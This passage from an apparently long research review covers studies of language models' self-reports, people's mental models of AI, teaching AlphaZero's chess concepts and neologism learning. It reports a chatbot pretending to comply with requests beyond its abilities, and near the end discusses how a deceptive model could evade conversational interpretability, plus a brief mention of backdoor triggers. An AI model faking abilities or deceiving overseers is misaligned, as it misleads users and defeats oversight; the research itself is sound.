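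To test this, Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its forecasts of its own rates from a description hardly improved, and the correlation rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. A model can therefore improve at one of these tasks without improving at the other, so success at one is not evidence of ability at the other.

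This training didn't consistently improve forecasts when the models could see the exact test items. Llama's score rose only from +0.45 to +0.50, and two of the other three models got worse. This is unexpected because a model that sees the items should be able to simulate its answer to each one, and so should benefit from the training. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the models already use such information when they see the items, but have difficulty estimating how their answers vary from one attempt to the next. They haven't tested this directly.

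The controls differ as well. Binder, Mayne and their colleagues used outsiders from different families, which are easier for a model to beat. Blandfort and Pawar added the question about AI agents in general and the average behaviour of other models, which are harder to beat. Still, the studies agree more than their titles suggest. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, outsiders' explanations provided most of the benefit, and the dispute is about the small remainder. Comparing models with near-twins on single answers would show whether any of that remainder is self-knowledge.

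### Training models to report accurately

Training might give models accurate knowledge of themselves if they lack it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the results of interpretability tools as the correct answers for training. In one task, the researchers took a feature from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, inserted it into an "explainer" model, and trained the explainer to describe the inputs that activate it. Two other tasks required the explainer to predict how a model's answer would change if researchers altered an activation or removed part of the input.

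These are scores for descriptions of new features, as judged by a language model on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, without training | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model has privileged access, because it explained its own features better than a different model of the same size and at least as well as one almost nine times larger. Its lead over both was much wider on ordinary activations, which the training hadn't covered. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, did just as well on both tests. By Song and colleagues' standard, the advantage therefore comes from the explainer being similar to the model it explains, not from being the same model. Engineers could use a closely related model as the explainer.

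In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that more faithfully reports what influenced their answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints, but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted training that would generalize more widely, so they used CHIVE's experiments on real conversations. They showed each model its own transcripts and asked, for example, whether renaming the parameters "max" and "min" would have changed its answer. The models learned to reply yes or no, and their replies improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which the training hadn't included.

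Training on CHIVE's full written explanations gave weaker, mixed results. This may be because many of those explanations were partly wrong, while each yes-or-no answer came from a measured outcome. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the successful training produced introspection. The models may have learned which edits usually matter, and an outsider could learn that too.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rewards a model when its description of its behaviour predicts what it does. The method needs no correct answers from outside. In one experiment, a model learned to generate flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. It also learned to state the bias for half of the coins. For another 40, it practised stating the bias and received a higher reward when the stated figure fitted its own flips.

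The researchers used the last ten coins to test whether the skill carried over. They compared stated with actual biases using R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as for a model that had been told the true biases of the 40 practice coins. The self-reports were accurate, but they don't show that the model had privileged knowledge of its biases, because anyone could work them out by counting the flips.

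### When training changes the behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that changing either a model's description of its behaviour or the behaviour itself can make the two match. The Self-CTRL experiments on refusals did both. When training changed the models' descriptions of which requests they would refuse, a separate auditor's success at predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When training changed the behaviour to fit the descriptions, failures on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. The second result is valuable for safety, but it doesn't show how the original model worked.

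Training can also change behaviour unintentionally. Suppose a film-review classifier mislabels 30% of reviews that contain a negation, and researchers train it to report that figure. If the same training also lowers the error rate to 15%, its report of 30% will be false even though it matches the training data.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour can change that behaviour. They trained four models on records of their tendency to agree, measured as how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" rather than "no". Training shifted this gap by about 27 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B and 5 for Gemma-4-31B. They conclude that the trained Llama's self-report partly described its behaviour before training. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training and score the self-report against the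 new results.

Gains in the accuracy of self-reports can be misleading. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. But the correlation between the other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical. Only about 0.09 of the gain was specific to Llama. For Gemma, about 0.29 of a 0.41 gain was specific, but the improvements didn't carry over consistently to other behaviours.

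Li and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the original model unchanged and training a copy to explain it. But training changes the copy, so the model giving the explanation is no longer exactly the one being explained.

### Is the report connected to the behaviour?

An accurate report could still come from a different process than the behaviour it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are accurate and caused by the process they describe. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random hidden preferences. For example, Gregor Samsa might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and less about its price. The training included the characters' choices but no descriptions of their preferences.

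The model learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately describe how it made them. Early in training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could tell which models reported accurately without reading their reports. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one model from each stage, and trained both models in a pair on the same new character. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of the network in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38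 in the accurate models, but it relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

This suggests that the accurate models used some of the same mechanisms to choose and to report. However, every accurate model came from the later stage and every inaccurate one from the earlier stage, so longer training could also explain the similarity. Comparing accurate and inaccurate models from the same stage would distinguish between the two explanations.

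## How accurate are the models that people form of AI systems?

An AI system's account of itself can be false, so its users mostly rely on models they have formed by watching it. People can predict some very complicated systems well, but they also make systematic mistakes, such as expecting an AI system to be more evenly skilled across subjects than it is. Their confidence is also a poor indicator of their accuracy.

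### How researchers find out what people believe

Researchers can't observe a belief directly, so they have to get people to express it. Sanchez and colleagues list many ways of doing this, including interviews, thinking aloud, "teach-back" (in which the participant explains the system to someone else), questionnaires, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting.

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they use the system. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) reports a think-aloud study in which 11 people played a word game with an AI agent. In the game, one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. One participant was confused to receive both "chill" and "hectic" as hints. Remarks like this show beliefs as they form, and can reveal ideas that the researchers would never have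 asked about. But people mention only what they notice and can put into words, and talking may change how they play.

A questionnaire makes people's beliefs easier to compare, because everyone answers the same questions. Gero and colleagues used the remarks to write one, which they gave to 89 online players. A questionnaire misses any belief its questions don't cover. It can also create beliefs, since someone who has never wondered whether the agent remembers earlier rounds still has to choose an answer.

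Researchers can test whether people can use what they believe about a system by asking them to forecast its next answer and scoring the forecasts. However, people can be right for the wrong reason. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant forecast the order of posts in a social media feed with 87% accuracy by putting the shorter post first, although the algorithm actually used likes, retweets and views. A forecast is therefore more informative when the participant also explains it.

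Researchers can also look for users' beliefs in records of ordinary use. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 WildChat conversations about Python programming, recorded in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot couldn't open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. A language model flagged 754 conversations, and the researchers checked each by hand. In 450 of them, the user asked for something that required an ability the chatbot lacked. These users weren't responding to a researcher, but some may have been testing the chatbot without expecting it to succeed. The records also don't always make users' beliefs clear. In an earlier round of analysis, the researchers couldn't agree on what users believed about the chatbot when they asked it whether a program "works".

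### When people can predict an algorithm

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the concept behind it comes to mind easily. The number of likes does, but the share of punctuation marks that are commas does not.
- **Compact:** it follows one concept, or several that people treat as one. Likes, views and retweets can all count as "engagement", but a mixture of likes, toxicity and recency has no such unity.
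- **Aligned:** it applies the concept as the person would. An algorithm that ranks posts by how caring they are fails this condition if it often misjudges them.

An algorithm doesn't have to be computationally simple to meet the three conditions. One that has GPT-4o rate the writing quality of each post meets them all, even though GPT-4o is a very large network. Counting first-person pronouns is trivial for a computer, but few people would think to do it.

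The researchers tested this on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms. Each participant saw a feed of political posts that one algorithm had ranked. They then practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback after each answer, and finally made predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was 85% for the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the others. Participants predicted even the hardest algorithm that met the conditions with 79.6% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the easiest that didn't.

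This is strong evidence that a complicated system can be predictable, but the theory is partly true by definition. If an algorithm is aligned, anyone who applies the right concept will mostly get the right answer. Whether people find that concept remains to be tested. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and they used pairs of posts that the algorithm had ranked far apart, which were presumably easier than closer pairs.

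### Why finding the rule was harder than applying it

Popowski and colleagues also asked participants to describe the algorithm, and rated how well each description matched it. Participants whose descriptions matched fully got 97.5% of their predictions right. Accuracy was 90% for a high but incomplete match, and 55% for no match.

Applying a correct rule is easy, because someone who knows that the feed ranks posts by likes only has to compare two numbers. Most people never worked out the correct rule. Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of participants had a high or full match when the algorithm met the three conditions, compared with under 1% otherwise. The 61% may be too high, because it represents 125 people, who would be roughly 50% of the participants if five algorithms had about 50 each. In the whole study, only 133 people had a high or full match.

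Finding the rule is harder because posts differ in many ways at once, and the feed doesn't show which difference matters. Participants tended to start with whatever was most visible. When the algorithm ignored engagement, 44% still believed that engagement played a part, and 19% wrongly believed that posting time did.

Feedback during practice didn't always correct these mistakes. When a prediction was wrong, many participants added another feature to their theory. One started with posting time, then added replies, retweets and likes, and wondered whether political text mattered too. Such theories rarely specified how the features combined, so almost any ranking could fit them. Further examples therefore did little to test them, like the triples that most of Wason's students chose.

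Sometimes participants could not have detected their mistake from the posts they saw. In the feed ranked by likes, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have put every pair in the same order. Participants who named one of these measures instead of likes could predict perfectly without learning that they were wrong. They would find out only if the measures disagreed, for example on a post with many views and few likes.

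The 97.5% figure comes from people who discovered the rule without help. They may have been unusually attentive, or have had one of the easier algorithms. Telling a randomly chosen half of the participants the rule would measure more directly how well people can apply it.

### Generalising from one answer to another

People usually decide what to trust a language model with after seeing it succeed or fail at something else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these judgements in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using the models of that period. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks.

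For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people who saw a model's answer to one didn't change their estimate of how likely it was to answer the other correctly. They were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. Some of their inferences were sensible but false. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position a player held in a puzzle about a football match, which made people more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got the second puzzle wrong.

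Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well their successes and failures matched people's expectations. If *b* is a person's confidence that the language model will be right, each question contributes:

- *b* if the model is right
- α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

They divided the total by its maximum, so a perfect score is 1. The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. It is 1 for someone who relies on the model whenever they are at least 50% confident, and 99 for someone who requires 99% confidence.

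| Language model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when the penalty for mistakes was low and the worst when it was high. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can create false confidence. But the differences in the last column are tiny, and each score is an estimate from 500 pairs of questions. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models. Even the evidence for this is indirect, because the values of *b* came from BERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained on the participants' judgements.

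He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, ran a related test with GPT-4o, using questions that have no correct answer. Participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for accurate predictions. He and colleagues model a prediction as:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice)

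Someone who predicts perfectly has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose people give away $30 out of $100 on average, GPT-4o gives $50, and Ann would give $10. If Ann's ρ is 0.5 and her *r* is 0.2, she predicts that GPT-4o will give $24, because she expects it to be like people in general, and especially like herself.

For every problem in the experiment, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's own. Participants' predictions also tended to follow their own choices. Their predictions of other people followed their own choices about as closely, but were considerably more accurate. The researchers found no evidence that experience with generative AI made predictions of GPT-4o more accurate.

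### Which feedback improves people's models

Telling people how well a system has performed improves their estimates, up to a point. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers had matched the two kinds of partner for accuracy.

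Participants who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, compared with 0.8 points for another person. Those who learned the actual scores after each set adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues analysed these beliefs with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as depending on ability minus difficulty, with some noise. They fitted it to participants' estimates of their partners' scores, so the results describe ability and difficulty as participants perceived them. For AI partners, a version with a separate ability for each topic gave held-out estimates a typical probability of about 18%, compared with about 16% for a version with a single ability and about 8% for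 random guessing among the 13 possible scores. People therefore notice that an AI system is better at some topics than at others.

Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. The less accurate AI partner, which the researchers had assembled from several language models to match the people's scores, got 62.5% of maths questions right but only 29.2% of art questions. After the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they already underestimated the AI at maths and video games.

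More practice with a system doesn't necessarily give people a more accurate model of it. In the word game, people who played ten rounds had no more accurate beliefs about the agent than people who played five. The agent didn't remember earlier rounds and rarely adjusted its hints after a wrong guess. The less successful half of players were more inclined to believe that it did both. Accurate beliefs may have helped the other half win, but losing may also have led people to look for a hidden strategy in confusing hints.

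The difference between the two studies may come from what the feedback revealed. Trivia players saw the number they had tried to estimate, but a lost round in the word game doesn't show whether the agent has a memory. Knowing how a system works also isn't always enough to predict its behaviour. The agent had access to a database with many facts about Paris, yet its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

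A system's replies can reinforce users' false beliefs about what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues found that when users assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked, it explicitly refused in only a minority of conversations. In others it hedged or pretended to comply. Among the most common misconceptions, it refused least often when the ability was easiest to fake. A user who receives a plausible summary of a web page has no reason to suspect that the chatbot never opened it.

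Explanations had the most uneven effect on confidence and accuracy in a small experiment by Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. In this simulatability test, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

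That gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence might also have come from thinking about each question a second time. Still, if an explanation makes people much more confident but hardly more accurate, they will rely on more wrong predictions than before.

The participants' comments suggest when explanations help. Some explanations gave a criterion that also answered the changed question. For example, GPT-4 had explained that school lunch programmes serve eligible students, which helped a participant predict its answer about whether lunch is guaranteed. Other explanations didn't address the detail that had changed. A few were persuasive but misleading. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to mispredict GPT-4's answer about police officers.

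### Can language models stand in for people?

Hong and Roth also gave the test to language models acting as judges. On the questions that people had answered, the judge's yes/no predictions matched theirs 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two people wouldn't always agree either, so we would need to know how often they do before attributing all of the mismatch to the judge.

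The effect of explanations differed much more. They raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge, about 31 for the weaker one, and 2 for people. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the judges also predicted other models' answers and could decline to guess. Some of their gain may come from attempting more questions once they had an explanation. Still, using only the judges would have led researchers to conclude that explanations help a great deal, when they barely helped the people in this experiment.

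This limits what we can conclude from the large simulatability studies by Mayne and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues, whose predictors were all language models. Their results show whether an explanation contains information that a language model can use. A human reader may overlook that information or be more easily misled by a confident tone. Using language models does make larger studies practical, and a study with 28 people is too small to detect modest gains.

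Training a substitute on human judgements seems to work better than asking a language model to predict them. In Vafa and colleagues' study, BERT had an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting whether people would revise their estimates, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4 after it saw ten examples. But BERT had learned mostly from pairs of questions that the researchers chose as likely to change people's minds, while the scores for the eight language models used random pairs. Researchers who use a substitute could have a small group of people judge a random sample of the same questions, and check whether explanations help the people and the substitute in the same cases.

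## Can a system teach people the concepts it uses?

The feed-ranking algorithms used concepts that people already had, such as the number of likes, and many people still failed to identify them. An AI system may also rely on a concept that has no human name. Until someone learns that concept, nobody can state the system's strategy or design a probe to test it. Researchers have tried to teach such concepts with examples and invented words, and some have proposed teaching them through conversation.

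### Finding chess concepts that people lack

AlphaZero is a good system to learn from because it plays chess better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its network, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

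They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. They found the weights without any human labels:

1. Take a position where two versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. One version was slightly stronger, so the disagreement probably reflects something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
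2. Let AlphaZero look ahead, and compare the sequence of moves it prefers with sequences it rates lower.
3. Find weights that give the preferred sequence a higher score at every step, or a lower one if the plan is to avoid something. Keep the weights small, and as many as possible at zero.

For example, if a layer had only three activations, they might be 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred sequence and 2, 3 and 4 in the other. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 3. The real layers had 16,384 activations each.

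Many of the resulting lists of weights represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept each list represented. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved earlier in training, which chose the teacher's top move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the lists.

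The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in the activations for grandmasters' games, and separately from patterns in the activations for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

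Neither filter is conclusive. The novelty score shows that AlphaZero's games represent a concept better than human games do, but a grandmaster might understand an idea and rarely get the chance to play it. Student networks trained on a concept's examples also improved at random positions, and did so more than students trained on random positions. The examples were clearly good training material, but some of what the students learned from them was probably general chess skill.

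### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then used the example positions as puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The study had three phases:

1. The player chose a move in about four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no names or descriptions of the concepts.
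3. The player chose a move in about four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers had divided the puzzles randomly between the first and last phases. They counted a choice as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
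| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

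Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They acknowledge that this description may be incomplete, and that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common. The player may therefore have learned something that nobody can yet write down. That could be useful in games, but other researchers can't test it as they could test a written rule.

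The overall improvement is probably not just luck. If the puzzles were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 50. But the first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three grandmasters together improved from 13 of 40 correct to 19 of 39, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because such a mixture of gains and losses implies one of at least about 0.3. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

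The study's main problem is that it had no control group, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. The players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its moves, but this doesn't show that they learned the particular concepts. They may have learned only that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles and started looking for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible to it because they already look for non-obvious ideas routinely.

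The researchers could have tested this without recruiting anyone else, by also giving each grandmaster puzzles for concepts that only the other players had studied. If the players had improved just as much on those puzzles, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's general style. If they had improved mainly on the concepts they had studied, that would have been good evidence that the concepts themselves can be taught.

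*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learn to solve puzzles by watching a demonstrator's solution, repeating it and then trying the puzzle alone. They pass their strategies down through chains of several generations of learners. Some chains include a machine with a counterintuitive strategy, while others contain only people, for comparison. The researchers planned to compare learners' scores and how often learners described the machine's strategy in writing. The written descriptions would help separate people who can state the strategy from those who can only use it.

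### Giving a concept a new word

Another way to teach people a concept is to create a word for it and ask the system what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new token and trained only its embedding. To teach a word for flattery, for example, they had a stronger model write three flattering answers to each of 700 questions. They added a request to each question, using the new word to ask for a flattering answer. They then adjusted the embedding to make the flattering answers more probable and Gemma's usual answers less probable.

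The training didn't include any definitions, but Gemma could often give a relevant reply when asked what a word meant. For example, the researchers had trained one word on incorrect answers, and Gemma described answers of that kind as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

Such a self-report could easily be false, but Hewitt and colleagues can test it with a method they call plug-in evaluation, which involves replacing the word in the prompt with the description. If the description captures what the word does to Gemma, it should change Gemma's answers in the same way.

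They measured success by how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers a word or description closed. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the word for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. When asked for synonyms of that word, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, closing 65% of the gap.

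The main experiment used 100 new questions for each of seven concepts. For the long descriptions, Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed Gemma's replies into an instruction. A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
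| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, but the synonyms were much weaker. The clearest failure was the word that made Gemma use "like" more often. Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and the best of them closed only 5% of the gap. Training for this word had started from the embedding of "single", so Gemma seems to have described the starting point and missed what training had changed. The word for short answers had similarly started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

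Plug-in evaluation identified the bad synonyms for the "like" word, but it can also overrate a synonym. "Accurate" closed 27% of the gap for short answers, although it doesn't mean "short". Part of this effect might come from asking for any special kind of answer, which the researchers could measure by trying random adjectives. Not every word has the effect, since "record" barely changed the number of sentences.

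The score of 127% for wrong answers is also suspicious because the description told Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to refuse to engage fully. Such replies are wrong, but the researchers had asked for training answers with factual errors or other flaws. A description can therefore pass the test by producing the measured property in a different way from the training answers. Comparing the answers on other properties too, such as length and coherence, would make this harder.

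A synonym can also work even if Gemma's explanation of the word is nonsense. When Gemma suggested "lack", its output described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included an invented pronunciation. But "lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, reducing its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect language models in ways people wouldn't expect. People may still be able to make sense of this example, since an answer that lacks most of its content will be short.

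A successful description also doesn't show that Gemma has privileged access to the word's meaning. Gemma's replies to the 12 questions contained examples of the behaviour as well as descriptions of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini included "like" in the instruction because Gemma used it so often in its replies. An outsider reading those replies could do the same. A description that predicts the word's effect is still useful for teaching, wherever it came from.

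The more important limitation is that all seven concepts already have human descriptions. The researchers chose the concepts and supplied the examples, so the results don't show that Gemma can explain a concept of its own. Another new word came closer to a concept without a human name. It stood for answers that are more probable according to Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. To test whether people could learn this concept too, researchers could give them Gemma's description of the word and ask which of two answers is more probable according to Gemini.

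### Teaching through conversation

The grandmasters couldn't use AlphaZero to find out what was wrong with their own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try a move and see how AlphaZero responds. This would be a counterfactual probe that doesn't depend on self-report, because the evidence would be AlphaZero's moves.

Kim and colleagues propose what they call agentic interpretability. A language model would hold a long conversation with a person, build up a picture of what the person knows and misunderstands, and use it to decide what to explain next. It would also offer explanations without being asked. This should help the person form a better mental model of the system.

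Their examples are hypothetical, and the paper proposes ways to evaluate the method but reports no experiment. In one example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then sets puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone and explains a new concept in small steps. In another, researchers alter a model's activations while it describes the effects, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery.

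Such a method would be hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of it. In an ordinary simulatability test, researchers can give the same explanation to 100 people, but here each person's questions and mistakes determine which explanation comes next, so people receive different lessons. Kim and colleagues call this the "human-entangled-in-the-loop" problem. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also objects that the interpretation depends on how the conversation goes, which makes it hard to reproduce a result or isolate its cause.

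Human tutoring has this problem too, and researchers can still study it by randomly assigning some people to a tutor and others to a textbook. They can reproduce the average difference between the groups even though they can't repeat the individual lessons. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring people on how well they predict the system's behaviour in new cases, or on whether they get better at a task such as chess. Researchers could also test whether the system's information about the learner matters by giving half the participants a system that uses someone else's profile. If those participants learn just as much as the rest, the benefit comes from having a conversation rather than from tailoring it to the learner.

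Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place of human learners while developing a method. This would save money, but Hong and Roth found that explanations helped language models much more than they helped people, so the final test would need human learners.

Even a cooperative system may be unable to identify what to teach. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they sometimes perform well and sometimes don't. They hope a person could help by asking the model what it would do in hypothetical cases, so that the two work out the answer together. But the model's predictions about itself can be false, so someone would have to run those cases and compare the results with the predictions. The conversation would then be another way to generate hypotheses to test in the usual cycle of probes.

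Another objection is that a conversation leaves no result for other researchers to examine. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a summary report at the end. The report would be most useful if it included specific predictions, which others could test without repeating the conversation.

Kim and colleagues concede that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a system that successfully deceives its users, because the system could leave out important behaviour. They think methods that examine the network directly may be more suitable for high-stakes uses. They also argue that a deceptive model would struggle to keep its story consistent through a long conversation. This argument is less convincing for a language model than for a human suspect, because the model can reprocess the whole transcript before each reply. Questioning the model while altering its activations is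 more promising, since researchers could compare its account with evidence from the network.

Modelling the user may also make deception easier. A system that models someone's beliefs can give the explanation that person is most likely to accept, whether or not it is true. Asking people how well they understand the system wouldn't reveal the deception. Testing how well they predict its behaviour could, but only for the kinds of behaviour tested.

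## Can behaviour alone show which strategy a system uses?

Strictly speaking, behaviour alone can't show which strategy a system uses. Researchers can't be sure from a finite set of tests how the system will treat every other input, and even if they had all its answers, more than one internal procedure could have produced them. They can still rule out many strategies by looking at more than whether the answers are right, and they can sometimes learn more by altering the system's activations.

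### Moore's unknown machine

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite series of experiments from outside can identify a completely unknown machine. His result covers finite automata, such as the sealed box that accepts strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of 3. Suppose a researcher tries every string of up to 20 letters, about two million of them, and the box follows this rule each time. A different box with fewer than 70 states could give the same two million answers and then accept every longer string. A machine with enough states can pass any finite set of tests and still behave differently on longer strings.

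The problem goes away if the researcher knows the maximum number of states. If two automata with *m* and *n* states ever give different verdicts, they do so on some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 letters. So if the box has at most three states, the researcher can prove a three-state model right by checking all 31 strings of up to four letters. For the same model, a limit of 10 states requires checking 4,095 strings, and a limit of 100 requires about 5 × 10³⁰. Cleverer tests need fewer strings, but the number still grows very fast, because the box might work like a combination lock and change its behaviour only after one particular long string.

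A language model runs on a finite computer, so it has a limit too, but the limit is far too large to be useful. In practice, researchers assume that a system treats similar inputs in similar ways. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail if someone has trained the system to react to a secret phrase.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

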